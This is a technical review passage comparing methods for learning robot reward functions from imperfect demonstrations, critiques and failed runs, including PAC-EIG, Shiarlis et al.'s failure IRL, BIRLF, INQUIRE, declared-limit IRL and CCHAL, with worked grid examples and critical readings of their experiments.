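In the experiments, ActiveVaR roughly matched both new methods in eight-by-eight grids where the robot could start anywhere. In ten-by-ten grids with two starting states, a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to states the robot visits often did best, reaching zero policy loss by the 50th query. Plain PAC-EIG did about as well as ActiveVaR, so the advantage came from the weighting.

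PAC-EIG has also been proven to eventually find a policy whose loss is below a chosen limit with a chosen probability. The bound on the number of demonstrations is far too large to plan with. It is about 100 billion for an eight-by-eight grid with four actions, α = 10, a discount of 0.9, and a 90% chance of losing less than 0.1. The proof is about demonstrated actions, so it does not directly cover good and bad labels.

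*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compared whole trajectories with single actions. The learner gained more information from a trajectory than from one action, but it gained even more from separately chosen actions when it received as many of them as the trajectory contained. In the grid with only a few kinds of cell, a trajectory lost most of its advantage over a single action, because one action in the right state gave almost all the information. The better choice therefore depends on how much effort each kind of question takes, as it did in the comparison between ARC and active sampling.

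These methods need a posterior over Q-values, which used to limit them to small grids. Bajgar and colleagues combined their fast variational method, QVIRL, with Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft game with continuous states. Both combinations learned much better than random querying did. For a larger project, ActiveVaR with QVIRL is a reasonable starting point, though the experiment used demonstrations rather than labels, and QVIRL may handle bad labels less well.

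#### Changing the room

If two rewards predict the same label for every trajectory possible in the room, no label can distinguish them. This is true of R1 and its shaped version when the robot can only move forwards after S. If someone moves the furniture so that the robot can step from S straight to the second tile, a label on crossing the carpet provides 0.138 nats of information about which of the two rewards is correct, starting from even odds.

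Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose among environments with different dynamics but the same reward. The learner first tries each environment to estimate the reward roughly. It then picks the environment that offers the most information about aspects of the reward that are still uncertain and that matter for acting well across the whole set. Villin et al. prove that after the first phase, the worst loss across the set shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments.

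In a test with 100 random mazes, a version without the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did with 100. This version often chose mazes in which the robot could not reach any goal. From the expert's aimless movement there, it could infer that all the reachable cells were equally valuable. The expert in this test deliberately varies its actions, and the learner knows by how much. A person might instead be confused by an impossible maze, so a critique project should probably stick to rooms where the robot can finish the task.

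### Critiques from people

Programs did all the marking in the critique experiments for ARC and ActiveVaR. Cui and Niekum planned a study in which people would divide and label a mobile robot's trajectories, which they noted would need a purpose-built interface. The closest evidence from human labellers is the study by Judah and colleagues described earlier, in which ten people marked good and bad actions in a strategy game. The participants could choose what to mark, so the study does not test whether a robot can choose well for them.

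Other studies with people used different kinds of feedback. Trinh and colleagues tested their stopping rule with human demonstrators and report that the robots reached the performance the users wanted without needing perfect demonstrations or too many of them. *FARPLS* (2024) describes a system that helps people compare pairs of robot trajectories by highlighting relevant features and key moments and prompting them as they work. The system made labellers significantly more consistent. The same aids could help people find where a segment should end. Callaghan (2024) also lets the robot choose between critiques and other kinds of feedback.

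*Robots That Know What to Ask* compared three ways for a robot to ask for help. Twelve people guided a real robot arm as it carried a mug across a table. The robot either asked for demonstrations without explanation, showed its current behaviour first, or named the feature it was unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop. Only naming the feature improved the learned reward on average. After watching the robot's behaviour, people often misidentified what it had failed to learn.

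The improvement from naming the feature was small, 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, and was found when the learner gave that feature extra weight in the new demonstrations. The differences were not significant when the learner used the same weighting for all three ways of asking. Participants reported similar workloads in all three cases. Five preferred the explanation, five preferred seeing the robot's behaviour and two preferred no guidance.

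The same problem could affect critiques, which also begin by showing a trajectory. Critiquing may be easier, because the expert only has to say which steps are wrong, not which feature the robot has misunderstood. But someone who overlooks the laptop may still mark a dangerous movement as good. The robot could name the feature it is unsure about before showing the trajectory, although this might make people judge that feature too harshly. A small pilot could name the feature for half the trajectories and compare how well each set of labels predicts the same people's later judgements.

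## Other ways to learn from bad demonstrations

A critique needs an expert to watch the robot and mark its steps. Many projects have only rougher evidence, such as a log of failed runs, a yes or no about a whole run, or demonstrations from several people who each do part of the task badly. Several methods learn from such evidence, each with its own definition of "bad". The label usually covers more than one step, so the learner has to infer what went wrong.

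### Moving away from failed runs

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) uses one label per run, success or failure. People who learn to drive by trial and error produce both kinds of run. A non-expert can also use a simulator to demonstrate failures at a task that only an expert could complete. Failed runs are difficult to learn from because they may be wrong throughout or in only one respect.

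Their method builds on maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes the entropy-seeking agent described earlier. It summarises a run by its feature totals, such as the number of steps on carpet, and finds the most random policy whose average totals match those of the successful runs. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and each feature's weight has two parts, w_D from the successes and w_F from the failures. In every round the program computes a policy for the current reward and then updates both parts:

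w_D ← w_D − η × (policy's average − successes' average)

w_F = (policy's average − failures' average) / λ

Here η is a small step size. The first update lowers the weight of any feature the policy collects more of than the successful runs did. The second gives a negative weight to any feature the policy collects less of than the failed runs did, which moves the policy further from those runs.

Suppose that in the carpet room one successful run stays on the tiles, one failed run crosses the carpet, and the current policy crosses the carpet half the time. With one feature for the carpet and one for the goal, the carpet's w_F is (0.5 − 1)/λ, or −0.5 at λ = 1. The goal's w_F is zero because every run reaches the goal. The failed run therefore lowers the reward for the carpet but not for the goal. To make the same distinction under the good-and-bad likelihood, the expert would have to label the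 two steps of that run separately.

A smaller λ gives the failures more influence. The program changes w_D gradually but recalculates w_F from scratch in each round, so the policy can swing back and forth. Shiarlis and colleagues reduce these swings by starting with a large λ, at which the failures have almost no effect, and lowering it over time.

The second update rewards the policy for moving away from the failures in any direction. Substituting the solution for w_F into the method's objective gives the policy's entropy plus 1/(2λ) times the squared distance between its feature averages and those of the failures. A policy that collects slightly more of a feature than the failed runs did is therefore rewarded for collecting still more, even if that feature caused the failures. Only the successful runs can correct this, which is another reason to introduce the failures late.

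Under the same objective, failed runs can change the robot's final behaviour in reachable states only if they start from different places than the successes, or if training stops before the policy exactly matches the successes' averages (this argument is original, not from the paper). If the successes and failures have the same distribution of starting states, an exact match also fixes the policy's distance from the failures. Training can then only maximise entropy, as in the ordinary method.

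#### How well it worked

The main tests used a simulated robot that had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. Shiarlis and colleagues generated the failures from a second reward, which they varied:

| Scenario | Successful runs aim to | Failed runs aim to |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | reach the target and avoid the obstacle | hit the obstacle |
| Overlapping | reach the target and avoid the obstacle | reach the target and hit the obstacle |
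| Complementary | reach the target | hit the obstacle |

In all three scenarios, the new method earned more of the successful runs' reward than the ordinary method did. In the complementary scenario, it was also better at avoiding what the failures aimed for. Nothing in the successful runs there showed that the obstacle mattered, so the learner could only get that information from the failures. In the contrasting scenario, the new method learned a low reward around the obstacle, while the ordinary method's reward was flat there.

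These runs seem to have used the same five starting states for successes and failures, and they stopped after 60 rounds. By the argument above, the advantage probably came from faster learning, or from better behaviour in situations the robot couldn't reach in training. In another test in the contrasting scenario, the method kept its advantage with as many as 2,000 starting states for the successes and only five for the failures.

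Shiarlis and colleagues also had 47 expert runs with a real telepresence robot. They made 59 failed runs in a simulator by deliberately driving into people, following them or standing next to them. Nobody knew the true reward, so they fitted one reward to each set of runs with the ordinary method, treated these rewards as the true ones and generated new demonstrations from them. Their method then recovered the behaviour better than the ordinary method did. This shows that their method can handle a problem with 837,808 states, but they did not run the learned policy on the robot.

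This method suits a project with many complete runs, a good set of features, and a model of the dynamics or enough data to learn one. It returns a single reward with no measure of its uncertainty. If an expert can say which step went wrong, averaging the features loses that information.

### A geometric term in the Bayesian likelihood

Xie, Li and Zhang also label whole runs in *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). People used virtual-reality controllers to make a simulated robot pick up objects, and a physics engine determined whether each grasp held. The failed attempts looked much like the successful ones until the last few steps, when the fingers landed slightly off a stable grip.

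Their method, Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Failure (BIRLF), uses the likelihood

P(runs | R) ∝ exp(α × sum of Q-values + β × ΔU)

The second term is geometric. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each statement that one action is at least as good as another limits the weights to one side of a plane. A demonstrated action defines one such plane for each alternative action, and so does the action the current policy would take in the same state. BIRLF measures how closely the directions of these two sets of planes agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. ΔU is the agreement in the successful runs minus the agreement in the failed runs, so it is high when the policy acts like the successful runs and unlike the failed ones.

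The first term is the problem because it sums the Q-values over all the runs, including the failed ones, so a reward that values the failed actions highly gets a higher likelihood. Suppose a failed run crosses the carpet, which is the best action under R1 but a serious mistake under R2. At α = 1, the first term favours R1 over R2 by exp(0.81 + 0.09), or about 2.5 to 1. Like the 2007 likelihood, the sum also lacks the normaliser over actions.

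In the carpet room, the geometric term easily corrects this. With one successful run by the tiles, one failed run across the carpet, and one feature each for the carpet and the goal, ΔU at the start cell is about 0.71 under R2 and −0.94 under R1. Xie and colleagues set β to 100, so this difference decides between the two rewards. But ΔU is an average and always lies between −1 and 1, while the sum of Q-values grows with every recorded step. With 10,000 steps, an average difference of 0.02 in Q between two rewards is enough to cancel the geometric term's largest possible effect.

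ΔU is also unreliable early in training, so Xie and colleagues tried a variant that adds a multiple of its absolute value. If a reward fits the failures better than the successes, the two geometric terms eventually cancel. They write that this leaves the original Bayesian method as a fallback, but the sum of Q-values still includes the failed runs, so the fallback treats them as good demonstrations. Anyone using BIRLF should include only the successful runs in that sum and restore the normaliser.

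Cui and Niekum's work already included a likelihood for bad segments. A year later, Xie and colleagues, who do not cite that work, believed theirs was the first attempt to learn from failure in a Bayesian framework.

They recorded 120 grasps for each of two objects. The table gives the error in reward relative to successful human runs when the data contained two successes for every failure. Methods that could use only successes received the same total number of runs.

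| Method | Learns from failures | Error, block | Error, mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRLF with the extra term | yes | 0.72% | 2.44% |
| BIRLF | yes | 0.78% | 3.12% |
| Semi-supervised method | yes | 1.15% | 5.19% |
| Gaussian process method | no | 3.65% | 6.29% |
| Maximum entropy method | no | 3.99% | 5.77% |
| Bayesian method of 2007 | no | 7.15% | 8.42% |

The results suggest that failures are useful, since the three methods that used them had the smallest errors. They provide less evidence about BIRLF's particular formula, because the test did not include the good-and-bad likelihood or a version of BIRLF without the failed runs' Q-values. Xie and colleagues also defined the true reward from the positions recorded in the demonstrations, which favours any policy that stays close to those positions.

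BIRLF handles continuous movements and needs no model of the dynamics. Neural networks learn the features and the policy while the robot practises in a simulator. For a grid or another small problem, however, the good-and-bad likelihood is simpler and easier to check.

### A yes or no for a whole trajectory

*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) lets a robot choose what kind of question to ask. The robot can request a demonstration, ask which of two trajectories is better, ask for a correction to a trajectory, or show one trajectory and ask for a yes or no.

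The formula for the last kind closely resembles Cui and Niekum's. The robot samples many trajectories from its starting state and computes a softmax over their total rewards. The probability of a "yes" is the shown trajectory's softmax probability, and the probability of a "no" is one minus that. Because the softmax compares complete trajectories, a "no" doesn't imply that every step was wrong.

However, a "no" about one trajectory among many gives very little information. The earlier limit for actions also applies to trajectories. With 100 sampled trajectories, a "no" can favour another reward over the flat one by at most 100 to 99, while a "yes" can favour it by up to 100 to 1. Matching the strongest possible "yes" would take about 460 "no" answers.

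The simulated teacher in the experiments followed a different rule, labelling a trajectory "yes" whenever its reward reached a threshold. If 30 of the 100 trajectories are good enough, this teacher approves all 30, but the learner's 100 probabilities of a "yes" add up to one, so its expected number of "yes" labels is only one. This is the problem of tied actions on a larger scale. A formula in which the probability of a "yes" rises as the reward passes a threshold would fit this teacher better, though the learner would then have to estimate the threshold too.

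#### When the robot chose to ask yes or no

Fitzgerald and colleagues tested the system on four simulated problems, with 20 questions in each. When it penalized every kind of question equally, the system rarely asked yes-or-no questions. In three of the problems, it asked for one demonstration and then mostly for comparisons. In the fourth, where it could not request demonstrations, it asked for 14 to 18 corrections and then switched to comparisons.

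The robot asked many more yes-or-no questions once the types of question had different costs: 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes or no. The increase came at the start in a control problem, in the middle when estimating a set of numbers directly, and throughout in the Lunar Lander game. The method divides the expected information by the logarithm of the cost, so a yes-or-no question, at 25% of the cost of a demonstration, had to offer 54% as much information to be the better choice. Dividing by the cost itself would probably have led the robot to ask even more of them.

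On average, choosing among question types worked better than using one type throughout or always asking for three demonstrations followed by comparisons. The advantage was clearest when the robot had to ask every question from the same starting state, where a second demonstration adds little to the first. All the answers came from a program that made no mistakes. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that when a person answers a yes-or-no question wrongly, the robot learns the opposite of what they meant, whereas a poor demonstration may still be partly right. They suggest using a separate confidence parameter for each kind of question.

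The system represents its uncertainty with several sets of reward weights, but these are not samples from a posterior. It starts each set at a random point and adjusts it to increase the likelihood of the answers. With only demonstrations and comparisons, the likelihood has a single peak, so given enough time the sets would all reach the same best fit or differ only in ways the answers don't determine. Their spread can therefore understate the uncertainty.

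INQUIRE is a good choice when people can give several kinds of feedback and some kinds take much more effort than others. If the expert is willing to mark where a trajectory goes wrong, this kind of critique makes better use of their viewing time than labelling the whole trajectory bad.

### Declared limits instead of probabilities

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does not use a probability model of the expert. The data come from several imperfect demonstrators, and the user states an upper limit on how much value each one loses compared with the best policy. A "bad" demonstrator is one with a high limit.

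The method keeps every reward that is consistent with all the limits. Write d_k for the share of discounted time that demonstrator k spends on each state-action pair, so that r·d_k is the demonstrator's average reward under a candidate r. The candidate survives if

max_d r·d − r·d_k ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k

where ε_k is the declared limit and the maximum is over all possible policies. These conditions are linear in r, so a standard linear program can search the remaining set. To give the limits a fixed meaning, Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all state-action pairs.

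The carpet room shows the idea without that scaling. Suppose the goal is worth 1, the carpet is worth an unknown c, and each demonstrator loses at most 0.1 in value at the start cell. If one demonstrator crosses the carpet, c must be at least −0.20, because crossing would lose more than 0.1 if c were lower. If another goes round, c can be at most 0.02. Together, the two imperfect demonstrations place c between −0.20 and 0.02.

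Under the declared limits, repeating a demonstration makes no difference. Suppose R1 is true, but nine people go round out of habit and one crosses. With the softmax at α = 10, the odds are 4.6 to 1 in favour of R2 over R1, because the nine demonstrations of going round together outweigh the single crossing. The declared limits rule out R2, since the person who crossed would lose 0.819 under it.

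#### The two recovery theorems

Both theorems concern the gap, the most that the truly optimal policy could lose under any reward still in the set. They assume that the declared limits never exclude the rewards the user wants to recover.

The first theorem covers demonstrators whose behaviour is close to optimal, either individually or as a mixture. For any weighted mixture of the demonstrators, the gap is at most the mixture's average limit plus the distance between the mixture's behaviour and the optimal behaviour, where the distance is the sum of the differences over all state-action pairs.

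The second theorem does not need anyone to be close to optimal. Call the optimal behaviour d* and take any reward r under which it loses more than δ. The theorem requires a demonstrator k who exposes this reward as wrong. There must be a reference reward r′, under which d* is optimal, that meets two conditions:

- moving from r′ to r increases the advantage of d* over demonstrator k;
- under r′, the loss of demonstrator k is within δ of the declared limit.

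If such a demonstrator exists for every such r, the gap is at most δ. This is because the loss of demonstrator k under r equals the loss of d* under r, which is more than δ, plus the advantage of d* over k, which is more than ε_k − δ. The total is more than ε_k, so r violates the limit and is ruled out.

The theorem allows for poor demonstrators, but its second condition is hard to meet in practice because the user must know almost exactly how poor they are. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such limits may not be available, and suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data.

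Even a gap of zero does not identify the reward, because the flat reward meets every limit and so always stays in the set. A declared limit restricts only how far a person fell short of the best behaviour. It doesn't mark any action as wrong, so it can't rule out the flat reward, whereas a single bad label does under the strict rule. Kim and colleagues deal with this in a separate step, by picking the reward that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a policy known to be poor, such as one that acts at random. A user who knows that one demonstrator beats another by some amount can add that as a further condition.

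#### The counterexample to fixed temperatures

Kim and colleagues also prove that a common alternative can fail however good the data are. This method fits one reward by maximum entropy, and the user sets a confidence parameter for each demonstrator in advance, based on the declared limits. For some constant C, they can construct data that bring the first theorem's bound as close to zero as desired, yet whichever reward the method returns, the optimal policy for that reward loses at least C. They prove the same for methods that learn from rankings of demonstrators.

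They explain that maximum likelihood tends to assign high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, even when it is a mistake. A softmax likelihood has the same tendency when it counts each repetition of a habit as independent evidence. But the proof covers only specific estimators that return a single reward, not a posterior that uses demonstrations labelled bad or one that infers the confidence parameters along with the reward.

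In their grid experiment, 20 portals offered shortcuts or detours, and each demonstrator knew how to use only one of them. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's loss under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With the maximum entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. That method used a confidence parameter of 1 throughout, and another value might have improved its results. The loss measure also has a weakness, because a flat reward would give a loss of zero, the best possible score.

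A test with a small language model avoids that weakness. Each of five demonstrators could use one arithmetic tool correctly and made mistakes with the other four. The learned reward model ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. A constant reward would score 50%. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, so it usually ranked the nearly correct answer higher.

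This approach is worth considering when several people are each competent at a different part of a task and someone can judge their overall skill. It is a poor fit when one expert labels individual steps, because it doesn't use those labels.

### Failures of the learned reward

In work on language models, "failure" can mean a failure of the learner instead of the demonstrator. *Learning from Failures* (2025) applies inverse reinforcement learning to models already trained with human feedback, to recover the reward that this training instilled. The data are pairs of outputs in which one is preferred. A pair counts as a failure if the reward learned so far ranks the two outputs in the wrong order or gives them nearly the same score. The method concentrates on these pairs, whereas the usual approach weights all pairs equally.

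The test task was to make a language model's output less toxic. The method recovered a better reward than standard inverse reinforcement learning, and that reward was also more useful for retraining a model.

Concentrating on failures is risky when some labels are wrong. Suppose 5% of the pairs have reversed labels and the current reward ranks 90% of all pairs correctly. The reversed pairs that it ranks correctly look like failures and make up 32% of the apparent failures. A user with noisy labels should therefore estimate how many are reversed before giving apparent failures extra weight. The method is useful for finding out what a trained model prefers when pairs of outputs are plentiful. It does not help with a robot's failed run, because there is no preferred alternative to compare the run with.

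### Sharing out the blame within a failed run

A failed run would be more informative if a program could find the steps that caused the failure. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) works towards this with records from hospitals and from a tutoring system for probability. A run counts as bad if the patient went into septic shock or the student learned little, and nobody labels the individual decisions within it.

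*Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Evolving Rewards* (2026) presents HALIDE, an earlier step in this work, which gives each student's whole run a weight that rises with how much the student learned. The task was to predict the choices of students in later semesters. THEMES, an earlier method trained only on the best students, had an overlap score of 0.603 between predicted and actual choices. Adding the weaker students with equal weights gave 0.573, and adding them with HALIDE's weights gave 0.658. The scores varied by 0.07 to 0.10 between tests, so the differences are suggestive at most. They fit the idea that bad demonstrations help only when the method accounts for their lower quality.

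The next method, Critical Contrast Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning (CCHAL), gives each decision its own weight:

1. A program ranks each run by its outcome and spreads that rank over the run's decisions. The decisions' average must be close to the run's rank, and similar decisions in similar states must get similar scores.
2. For each state, it finds the 15 most similar states in successful runs and the 15 most similar in failed runs. It compares only patients who started with the same level of risk.
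3. It measures how differently the two groups acted. The score is zero if they acted alike and higher if they tended to choose different actions.
4. It multiplies the two scores and trains a policy on the successful runs, with more weight on the decisions that score highly.
5. It learns a reward under which successful runs score higher than failed ones, comparing them in pairs.

Suppose the two possible actions are treat and wait. If the action was treat in 13 of the 15 successful neighbours and only 2 of the 15 failed ones, the score in the third step is 0.33 before a final rescaling. If it was treat in 13 neighbours from each group, the score is zero and the decision has no influence on the policy, whatever the outcome.

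CCHAL therefore identifies the kinds of state where decisions seem to matter, but not the step where a particular run went wrong. In the reward-learning stage, it weights each step of a failed run by the quality score from the method's first stage and by how often failed runs took that action. This weighting may be backwards, because the decisions that look worst get the lowest quality scores and so can have the least influence on the comparison.

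The table shows the overlap between predicted and actual expert decisions. The last column is for a version that learned its reward without failed runs.

| Data | THEMES | CCHAL | CCHAL, no failed runs in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | 0.744 | 0.794 | 0.540 |
| Christiana Care | 0.517 | 0.605 | 0.468 |
| MIMIC-III, intensive care | 0.883 | 0.890 | 0.776 |
| Tutoring system | 0.617 | 0.633 | 0.623 |

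Islam takes the drop in the last column as evidence that failed runs matter. But on the hospital data, removing any one of CCHAL's three additions made it perform well below THEMES, which has none of them. The additions evidently depend on each other, so the drop does not measure what failed runs contribute on their own. Islam also reports in the dissertation's abstract that CCHAL outperforms HALIDE, but HALIDE is not in the results table.

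Agreement with past experts is also a limited test. In one patient's record, CCHAL recommended treatment about seven hours before the clinicians gave it. Nobody can tell from the record whether earlier treatment would have helped.

*TW-CRL* has a similar aim in robotics. It uses the timing of events in successful and failed runs to identify states associated with success or failure, including "trap states" from which the robot cannot recover. In navigation and manipulation tasks, it learned more efficiently than earlier methods.

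These comparisons need many runs because they depend on finding similar states in both groups. The hospital datasets each contained about 3,700 to 8,200 runs. With ten failed runs and an expert who has an hour to spare, it makes more sense to ask the expert where each run went wrong and use the good-and-bad likelihood.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Type of label | Needs known dynamics? | Output |
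|---|---|---|---|
| Good-and-bad likelihood (Cui and Niekum) | Good or bad for each segment | Yes | Distribution over rewards |
| Learning from failure (Shiarlis and colleagues) | Success or failure for each run | Yes, though it can use a model learned from data | Single reward and its policy |
| BIRLF (Xie and colleagues) | Success or failure for each run | No, but the robot must practise in a simulator | Single sampled reward and a policy |
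| INQUIRE (Fitzgerald and colleagues) | Yes or no for each trajectory, plus demonstrations, comparisons and corrections | Yes, or a simulator to generate trajectories | Average of a collection of fitted rewards |
| Declared limits (Kim and colleagues) | A limit on each demonstrator's loss | Yes for the exact version; the large-scale version uses recorded transitions | Set of rewards, from which the user selects one |
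| Failure-aware method for language models | The preferred output in each pair | No | Single reward |
| CCHAL (Islam) | An outcome for each run | No | Policy, with a reward learned along the way |
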